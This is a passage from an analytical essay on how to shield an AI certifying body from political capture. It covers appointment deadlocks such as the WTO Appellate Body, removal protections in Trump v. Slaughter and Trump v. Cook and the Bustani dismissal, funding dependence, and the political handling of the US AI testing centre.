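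Sitting members can also choose their successors, and some proposals for governing AI companies use this arrangement. It prevents outsiders from packing the body or leaving its seats vacant. The Federal Reserve partly works this way, since its governors approve the presidents of its regional banks. In December 2025, as Trump sought more influence over the Fed, the governors voted unanimously to reappoint regional presidents. Ma (2025), *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move*, interprets the vote as protecting the Fed from him. However, members may pick people who think as they do. If a certifying body's first members were too cautious to end exclusivity under any circumstances, their successors probably would be too, and no government could correct this by making better appointments.

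### How the WTO's Appellate Body ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between governments. A panel hears the case first, and a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each appeal. Judges serve four-year terms, renewable once. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment by objecting at the meeting.

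The consensus requirement had already caused the earlier system to break down. Before 1995, a panel's ruling became binding only if every government accepted it, and from the early 1980s losing governments increasingly refused. The WTO's founders reversed the rule, so that a ruling now takes effect unless every government, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Van den Bossche (2021), in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, calls this quasi-automatic. But the founders kept consensus for choosing judges, so any one government could still block an appointment.

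The United States began by opposing the reappointment of a single WTO Appellate Body judge, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, in 2016. The Obama administration argued that Chang had strayed from the role WTO members had assigned. Other judges could conclude that their rulings might affect their own reappointment. Brazil, India, South Korea and Mexico proposed a single, longer term, which would have removed this pressure, but the US rejected the idea, as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *U.S. rejects proposal to end Appellate Body reappointment, extend term lengths*.

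In 2017 the Trump administration stopped WTO members from starting the process of filling vacancies on the Appellate Body. At first it objected mainly to Rule 15, which let judges finish their cases after their terms ended. The Appellate Body had written this rule itself, and the US argued that only the member governments could decide who served. The US later added that the judges had gone beyond the treaties on subsidies and anti-dumping duties, given opinions not needed to resolve the disputes, and missed the 90-day deadline for appeals. Earlier administrations had made most of the same complaints.

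Some of the US objections had a basis. The treaty sets a 90-day limit on appeals, and in December 2018 the European Union, China, Canada and others offered to amend it so that the parties could agree on extensions. They also offered to let departing judges finish only those cases in which they had already held a hearing. The US rejected the package, and in October 2019 it rejected a further compromise. Van den Bossche, who sat on the Appellate Body until 2019 and so is not a neutral source, writes that the US never proposed specific changes.

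When the US blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, over twenty governments pointed out that the treaty says "Vacancies shall be filled as they arise." The US replied by listing other "shall" provisions that it said the judges had ignored, according to *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019). Even if a panel had ruled on the question, its ruling could have been appealed to the Appellate Body, which was running out of judges.

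By late 2018 only three judges were left. Two of them finished their terms on 10 December 2019, and from the next day the Appellate Body could not hear new appeals. One departing judge had declined to continue with old cases, so Rule 15 was little help, and the judges finished only three of the 13 appeals then pending. The last judge's term ended on 30 November 2020.

The lack of appeal judges also weakened the panels. A panel's ruling binds no one during an appeal, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case pending indefinitely. Governments brought 39 new disputes in 2018, but only 5 in 2020 and 8 in the first nine months of 2021, although the pandemic may explain part of the fall. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges. The US refused again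 and said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Longer terms would have slowed the Appellate Body's collapse. If a body has N members serving T-year terms, needs q of them to act, and nobody replaces those who leave, it stops working after about (N − q + 1) × T / N years. For the Appellate Body, with seven members, a quorum of three, four-year terms and no reappointments, that is about 2.9 years. It actually took about two and a half years from the first unfilled vacancy. A nine-member certifying body with nine-year terms and a quorum of five would last about five years. That might outlast one hostile government, but probably not a state that had decided it was better off without the body. The default rule determines whether an empty certifying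 body would help the states that want exclusivity to continue or those that want it to end.

### Keeping seats filled

Holdover terms, under which members stay until someone replaces them, are the simplest remedy. Stephen Miran's term as a Federal Reserve governor ended in January 2026, but he kept voting until Warsh took over the seat in May. Holdovers have no job security, because an appointer can leave them in place if it likes their decisions or name a successor at any time if it doesn't. Holdover terms also benefit anyone who prefers the current member to any likely replacement, as a Democratic Senate might prefer Powell. A limit of a year or so would reduce both problems, but the seat would be empty once the limit passed. The founding treaty would have to contain the rule, because Rule 15 was easy to attack once the judges had written it for themselves.

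An appointment deadline has force only if the choice passes to somebody else when it expires. WTO members proposed 30 days for nominating candidates and another 60 for a selection committee to recommend some of them, but a timetable like this needs the consent of the same government that is blocking the appointments. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides a fallback appointer for arbitration. When China refused to take part in the case that the Philippines brought in 2013, the president of the sea tribunal in Hamburg appointed the missing arbitrators. The arbitrators ruled mostly for the Philippines in 2016, and China rejected the ruling. A fallback appointer can fill the seats but can't make a powerful state accept the result. Any side that expects to like the fallback's choices also has a reason to let the deadline pass.

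The fallback could be a vote of all the member states. In *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, Pan re-examines a proposal for the WTO's General Council to make the appointments itself. The treaty allows the Council to vote if consensus fails. Voting would end the veto, but an outvoted state might leave. The WTO could carry on without one of its members more easily than a ban on frontier AI could survive the departure of the United States or China.

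The states could agree in advance on a reserve list of substitutes, with the next one stepping in whenever a seat fell vacant. As long as the list lasted, nobody could leave the body short of members by blocking appointments. But the states would have to agree on perhaps twice as many people, and the substitutes would have to avoid ties to the industry for years while waiting for a seat that might never open. Their knowledge of AI would also go out of date quickly. If everybody knew who was next, a state that preferred that substitute to a sitting member would have a reason to force the member out. Drawing the substitute by lot would weaken that incentive, because the state couldn't be sure who would take the seat.

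States that lose patience can also set up a parallel body. In 2020, 16 WTO members announced an arrangement to arbitrate appeals among themselves, and more have joined since. It binds only those who sign, which is tolerable in trade because most disputes involve two governments. A certifying body's decision, however, has to hold for everyone. If two rival bodies disagreed about whether the ban had ended, each developer would follow the one it preferred.

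## Protection against removal

A long term protects an official only if the appointer can't cut it short. On a nine-member body with nine-year terms, a single dismissal could give a four-year appointer a majority. The power to dismiss also affects officials who keep their jobs. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in 1988 that if the US president could remove members of a commission at will, the "coercive influence" of that power would threaten the commission's independence. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes this passage and criticises the Supreme Court for abandoning that view in June 2026.

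The usual defence is for-cause removal, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct.

### What a removal rule has to settle

A for-cause rule has to specify the permitted grounds. A 1914 statute allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve Act requires "cause" but doesn't define it. A vague ground makes it easier to remove a member on a pretext, while a short list may prevent the removal of a member who fails in a way the drafters did not foresee.

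The appointer, a court or the official's colleagues must then decide whether the ground for removal exists. An appointer who both makes the accusation and rules on it has little reason to be fair, so the official needs notice of the charges, a hearing at which to answer them, and a court that can review the dismissal.

The rule should also specify whether the official stays in office during a dispute over removal, which can matter more than who wins. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the FTC commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that the dismissal was illegal, but Roosevelt had replaced Humphrey long before then.

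### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

The 1935 ruling became the legal foundation of American independent agencies. The justices had to reconcile it with *Myers v. United States* (1926), which had let the president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. They reasoned that a postmaster carries out the president's orders, whereas the FTC mostly did work resembling that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could protect FTC commissioners from removal. Later justices found this distinction increasingly hard to defend, and from 2010 they refused to extend it to new kinds of agency.

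In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), striking down the commissioners' protection against removal and overruling what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

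Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so anyone else who exercises it does so on the president's behalf. The president answers to the voters for the result, and he can't answer for officials he can't legally remove. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues on behalf of the United States. Roberts considered all of this executive work, so he concluded that the FTC's commissioners must be removable at will.

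Roberts also doubted that agencies like the FTC had ever been independent of politics. Officials whom the president can't dismiss still depend on Congress for money and legal authority, and he thought this made them pay more attention to Congress. This part of the argument doesn't depend on American constitutional law. A rule that stops one powerful actor from dismissing the members of a certifying body may leave them more exposed to another.

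Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress had been creating commissions with some independence since 1887. She also asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt from the new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The research service expects that the president can now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The FTC, designed for five commissioners from both parties, had two left at the time of the ruling, both from the president's party, the National Law Review reported.

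The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect from removal officials who exercise no executive power, and they mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as a possible example of non-executive power. They also left open the cases of the Federal Reserve and specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Biden had appointed Lisa Cook to a term that runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who directs the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, Cook had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors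 had filed no charges by October 2026. Less than half an hour after the letter appeared, Trump demanded her resignation on social media. Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal, the first any president had sent to a Federal Reserve governor.

The government argued that courts can't review a president's finding of cause. Roberts replied that Congress had neither allowed removal at will nor excluded the courts, so judges had to work out what "cause" means. The government then proposed that it cover any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence". Cook's lawyers proposed that it cover only poor performance in office or ineligibility for office, so that nothing she had done before joining the board could justify removal.

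Roberts rejected both definitions. He set "a substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. In his view, judges should ask whether the accusation shows unfitness or is a way to obtain a "more congenial" replacement. Without that limit, he reasoned, any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind.

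No court has finally decided the most important question in Cook's case, which is whether a false statement on a private mortgage form, made before someone took office, is serious enough or close enough to a central banker's duties to justify removal. Nor has any court established whether Cook made such a statement. Roberts called the review "deferential" but did not explain how far judges should accept the president's account of disputed facts. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that a brief order in autumn 2025 would have let the lower courts proceed with the case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

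The justices decided the case on procedure instead. Under a rule the court had stated in 1901, an official with a fixed term who is protected from removal at will must receive notice and a hearing before being removed. At a minimum, Trump owed Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. An exchange of documents would meet this requirement, but a social media post demanding that she resign did not.

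Roberts also confirmed that a judge may keep a governor in office while the lawsuit continues. Otherwise a president could remove someone for an absurd reason and benefit from the vacancy for years. The Supreme Court blocked a lower court's order reinstating Slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), and she stayed out of her job until she lost her case. Cook, by contrast, was still a governor in November 2026, almost fifteen months after Trump's letter.

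The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing to its predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both were largely beyond the president's control. The president appointed, and could remove, only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the rest. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that this reasoning was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and deserved more than a few paragraphs. Her objection has force because the Federal Reserve also regulates private banks, and regulating private companies was part of what made the FTC executive.

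The Second Bank's history also shows a limit of removal protection. President Andrew Jackson couldn't dismiss the stockholders' directors, so in 1832 he vetoed the renewal of the bank's charter, and voters re-elected him.

### A hearing before the president's advisers

Roberts noted in a footnote that Trump was free to try again. By early August the administration was pressing ahead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). On 9 October the White House announced a "committee of inquiry", the same name as a panel that President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials. Roberts had cited Taft's panel as more than the law requires. Trump wrote in a memo that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's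 Lisa Cook* (2026).

The committee's three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump put in charge of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. They will advise on whether there is cause to fire Cook. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) describes a letter in which her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the panel "demonstrably biased". Lowell added that Cook would be at central-banking meetings in Europe on 5 November and could not appear until after the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December.

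The White House moved the hearing to 14 December. In mid-November Lowell wrote that Cook would not attend under the current terms. She would consider it if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that officials have threatened to go ahead without her and draw "adverse inferences" from her absence.

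Both sides are preparing for the next lawsuit. If Trump dismisses Cook after the hearing, the government can argue that she received the process the Supreme Court required and chose not to use it. Cook can argue that a hearing is worthless when the person making the final decision announced it a year earlier and picked the panel from his own appointees. The *Cook* opinion does not settle this, because it describes what the accused official must receive but barely addresses who should conduct the hearing. The hearing requirement has given Cook more time, but whether she keeps the job probably depends on what judges eventually accept as cause.

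A for-cause rule also gives a hostile government a reason to look for a cause. Most people who have bought a house, paid taxes and filled in disclosure forms for decades have made some mistake. The home governments of a certifying body's members could search these records for one, along with any applications for security clearance. Limiting the grounds for removal to conduct in office would make most of this material useless, though it would also protect a member who had lied to get the appointment.

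### Dismissal for reporting bad news

*Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials who only investigate and report from removal, so one possible design is a certifying body that publishes findings and leaves the decision to politicians. The dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official American figures on jobs and prices, suggests that even a body that only reports can attract political pressure.

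On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The statute gives commissioners a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal, so she had no protection. Her bureau had published unwelcome numbers, including revisions it routinely makes as late survey responses arrive, and she had made no policy decision.

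Replacing a labour statistics commissioner doesn't easily change the numbers, because career staff compile them by published methods and commissioners normally see them only when they are nearly final. A certifying body would have less protection of this kind, because its members would have to judge from incomplete evidence whether safety research has progressed far enough, and no published formula settles that question. New members could reach a different finding from the same evidence without falsifying anything.

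### Europe's central bankers

The European Central Bank's statute, which is part of the EU treaties, gives governments no role in dismissing members of the bank's executive board. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member early, and only at the request of the board or the bank's Governing Council, which consists of the board members and the heads of the euro countries' central banks. The permitted grounds are serious misconduct and no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

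National central bank governors have weaker protection, because their own countries can dismiss them. The grounds for dismissal are the same, and the governor or the Governing Council can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice. The first such case arose after Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in February 2018 on suspicion of bribery and barred him from performing his duties while it investigated.

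Latvia argued that it had not dismissed its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because it had only barred him from the job temporarily. In February 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that such a ban counts as removal, because otherwise a state could sideline a governor for as long as it liked, or use the threat of suspension to influence decisions. Latvia therefore had to show sufficient signs of serious misconduct, and the judges found no evidence for the accusation in the documents it had supplied. They annulled the ban. This was unusual, because the Court normally declares that a state has broken EU law and leaves the state to correct its own measures.

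Rimšēvičs returned to work and served until his term ended in December 2019. Four years later a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, though he could appeal. The treaty rule may have kept a corrupt governor in office for ten months. It did not stop the prosecution, and Latvia could have kept Rimšēvičs out by giving the judges evidence in 2018 or 2019. A certifying body would find this problem harder, because a bribed member might help end exclusivity before the next court date.

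The judgment also took a year. In the meantime, an interim order let Rimšēvičs name a substitute for the Governing Council, so Latvia remained represented there. A certifying body could use a similar arrangement if the suspended member, rather than the suspending state, chose the substitute.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) resembles a certifying body more closely than a central bank does, because its inspectors judge whether states have complied with a treaty on a dangerous technology. That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and has no procedure for removing them.

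The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani was the first director-general of the OPCW. In 2000 the member states unanimously re-elected him for a term ending in May 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have meant OPCW inspections there while the American government was building its case for war.

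A no-confidence motion against José Bustani, Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), failed in its Executive Council in March 2002. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, then obtained a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him. Only votes for and against counted towards the required two-thirds majority, so about a third of the membership was enough to end a term that every member had approved two years earlier.

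Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that international officials would be open to political pressure if the states that appointed them could end their terms at will. They held that a fixed term could be cut short only in exceptional cases and with proper procedural safeguards. They awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

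Bustani did not ask for his job back, and by the time of the judgment his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had held it for a year. The tribunal could not reopen the decisions the organisation had made in the meantime. The United States had also invaded Iraq four months before the judgment. Nobody can know whether inspections under Bustani would have changed that, but compensation could not make up for the lost opportunity. The OPCW paid the award out of its own budget, so the United States, which had led the campaign against him, bore only its usual share of the cost.

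Rimšēvičs got his office back because the Court of Justice could cancel a state's measure directly and Latvia obeyed. Latvia also had much to lose by defying the EU over one official, whereas the United States had no comparable reason to worry about a labour tribunal.

| Office | Permitted grounds | Who decides | Position during a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner, since June 2026 | None needed | President | Out of office |
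| Federal Reserve governor | "Cause", only partly defined | President, subject to court review | In office if a judge orders it |
| US labour statistics commissioner | None needed | President | Out of office |
| European Central Bank board member | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the job's conditions | Court of Justice | In office until the Court rules |
| Euro-area national governor | The same | National authorities, subject to Court of Justice review | Depends on the Court's interim orders |
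| OPCW director-general in 2002 | None stated in the convention | Member states | Out of office |

### Removal rules for a certifying body

Congress would now struggle to give the members of an American certifying body secure tenure. A body that decided when companies could resume frontier AI development would be applying the law to private firms, which the *Slaughter* majority regards as executive work. The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the precedent of the early national banks, and AI safety has no founding-era equivalent. Giving the task to the Federal Reserve itself might not solve the problem, because Roberts wrote in a footnote in *Cook* that the ruling doesn't endorse giving the bank new regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

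Congress could still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members before it can act, or to make decisions by more than a simple majority. If the Senate also has to confirm replacements, a president who fires the members can't quickly fill the body with allies. But he can leave it unable to act, and whether that serves his purposes would depend on the default rule for what happens when the body doesn't act.

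An international body would largely avoid the constitutional objection to protecting members from removal, because its members would not be exercising the American president's powers. But its findings might not bind anyone in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone as law that American courts could enforce. Congress would probably have to pass its own ban and say how the body's certificate would affect it, and a later Congress could change that statute.

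A founding treaty could copy the strongest European rules by limiting dismissal to serious misconduct or incapacity, treating suspension as removal, and keeping members in post until a court had ruled. It could also leave the decision to the other members, as the statute of the International Court of Justice does. A judge there loses office only if all the other judges agree that the judge no longer meets the required conditions. On a nine-member certifying body, removal would take eight votes, so a state would need to persuade members it had not appointed. However, one loyal colleague could block the removal of a member who was taking money from an AI company. Requiring six of the eight votes would reduce that danger and still make a political purge difficult.

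Misconduct would need a careful definition. Hidden financial interests and leaks of dangerous technical information are obvious grounds for removal. Members should not be removed for voting to end exclusivity, even if other members consider the vote reckless and the consequences could be catastrophic, because every vote would then put someone's job at risk. States that want protection against a reckless decision need a way to challenge the decision itself.

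All these rules depend on the member states accepting a court's judgment against themselves. Within a country or the EU, courts can enforce a dismissal ruling against a government because other officials obey them. Nobody has that authority between the United States and China. A treaty could at least make an unlawful dismissal void, so that the body continued to count the dismissed member's vote and other states continued to recognise its decisions. That would have helped Bustani more than the three further years' salary he received.

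Rules against removal would not protect a member whose government can coerce them directly. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, disappeared on a trip home. Chinese authorities announced a bribery investigation, and Interpol accepted his resignation. A Chinese court later sentenced him to more than thirteen years in prison. A certifying body could refuse to accept any resignation until the member confirmed it in front of colleagues at its headquarters. It could also require members to vote there, so that no government could extract a vote from someone in its custody.

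## Control of money, staff and information

A state that can't dismiss the members of a certifying body can still stop them from doing their job by withholding their funding, influencing whom they hire or keeping evidence from them. None of this requires a charge of misconduct, so rules limiting removal don't prevent it.

The threat of a budget cut is often enough to influence findings. Members who expect an unwelcome finding to lead to a cut have a reason to soften it, and outsiders may not notice. The threat also recurs more often than reappointment does. A member with a single nine-year term will see nine budgets if the states vote the money every year, but only one or two if they set it for six years at a time.

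### Where the money comes from

The Federal Reserve has unusually strong financial protection because it earns its own income. It pays its expenses from interest on its government bonds and fees for services to banks, and sends what is left to the Treasury. Congress does not vote on its budget. After interest rates rose in 2022, the Fed paid banks more interest than it earned on its bonds. It kept operating by recording the losses as a sum to recover from later profits. It could do this because it creates the money it spends, a power no certifying body will have.

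An endowment is the nearest substitute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the US government's AI testing centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A fund that spent 4 per cent of its capital each year would need $2.5 billion to produce that much. States rich enough to build a frontier consortium could afford it, but a country whose banks held the fund could freeze it, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

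Independent income also protects an agency only while its leader wants to use it. In 2010 Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a yearly cap. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget chief, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the cap almost in half.

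Most agencies depend on appropriations that a legislature must approve each year. The AI testing centre received $10 million a year in fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could use more. Obernolte's bill would give it $20 million a year, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment for $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits how much a bill may authorise. A body that relies on appropriations can therefore stay small even when few politicians oppose it.

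A levy on industry avoids a yearly budget vote. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of renewal with the companies. Since they began in 1992, the fees have come with deadlines for the agency's decisions.

Most international bodies charge member states dues based on wealth, and a state can refuse to pay. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, voted to admit Palestine. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to UN bodies that do this, so the United States stopped paying its 22 per cent of the budget. Congress had written the penalty in advance, so no official had to decide to punish UNESCO. A legislature could likewise pass a law that would end payments to a certifying body on the day the body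 lifted exclusivity.

If a state that pays a share s of the budget stops paying, a body with R years of spending in reserve can keep operating at full size for R/s years. With one year's spending in reserve, that is about four and a half years if the state paid 22 per cent of the budget and two years if it paid half. A consortium dominated by one or two rich states would be closer to the second case.

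### What the World Health Organization's donors did

Donors can also control an international body by giving it money. By 2020–21, dues supplied less than a fifth of the budget of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Governments and foundations provided most of the rest as voluntary contributions, and they earmarked most of this money, so WHO could spend it only on programmes the donors had chosen. Polio eradication attracted much more money than work on heart disease and diabetes, which kill far more people.

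Earmarked funding could bias a certifying body without corrupting anyone. A state that wanted exclusivity to last could pay generously for research into how AI systems escape control and give nothing for research into whether defences had improved. Even if everything the body published were accurate, the evidence for ending exclusivity would look weak.

WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise dues gradually until they covered half of the core budget. Before dues reached that level, WHO lost its largest contributor, the United States, which had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff. The remaining members approved a 20 per cent rise in dues, which replaced only part of the lost money.

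The United States also left without paying about $260 million in dues, although Congress had made payment a condition of leaving when it approved membership in 1948. WHO had no way to collect the money. It also lost information almost a year before the withdrawal took legal effect, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its staff within days of Trump's order to stop communicating with WHO.

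| Source of money | Example | Who can cut it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | Federal Reserve | Legislature, by changing the law | Few bodies can earn any |
| Annual appropriations | US AI testing centre | Legislature, every year | Doing nothing keeps the budget low |
| Levy on industry | US drug-review fees | Legislature, at each renewal | Payers bargain over the terms |
| Dues from states | UNESCO | Any state that stops paying | One large payer can cause a crisis |
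| Earmarked gifts | WHO | Each donor | Donors choose the work |

### The American testing centre

The US government already has a small office that examines frontier models, often before release. It can't block a model, and no statute sets out its duties. Its record therefore shows what can happen to AI evaluators who have no insulation, but not whether insulation works.

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the department's scientific agencies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025)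 described the renamed centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then within days replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official explained only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

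In May the centre announced new testing agreements with AI companies. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the web page describing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

Trump signed an order on 2 June telling the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.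 A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The worry about misuse was reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker. But political appointees, not the testers, decided what the centre could publish. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to let the centre resume publishing as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

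Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, citing reports that the White House had forced them out. The evidence that the White House forced a director out is stronger for Burns than for Fall.

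After officials told the centre to stop publishing model reviews, they still let it publish on the abilities of foreign competitors' products. In July the centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The centre also published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Khanna complained that even its work on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In late 2026 the centre was still asking for public comments on draft guidance about evaluation methods.

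On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in three years. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who asked for anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

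Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring it attention and money, and events in June gave this view some support. CAISI had tested at least one of Anthropic's newest models only days before the administration restricted them, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the outcome. The decision depended on a contest among people with access to the president. If nobody has a legal duty to act on an evaluator's findings, the evaluator may have to choose between influence and independence.

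### A regulator run by the industry

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both models. OpenAI changed one of its models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The restrictions also led to a rival plan for an independent AI regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in July.

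FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private non-profit that American brokerage firms pay for and generally have to join. It writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Google proposed a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and evaluators would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

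*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any federal agency, so Thomas relies on a private organisation's board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

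The board would largely renew itself. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but candidates wouldn't need its approval to take office, so it couldn't empty the board by doing nothing. Because this procedure can't produce the first independent governors, Congress would have to name them in the statute or set up a committee to choose them.

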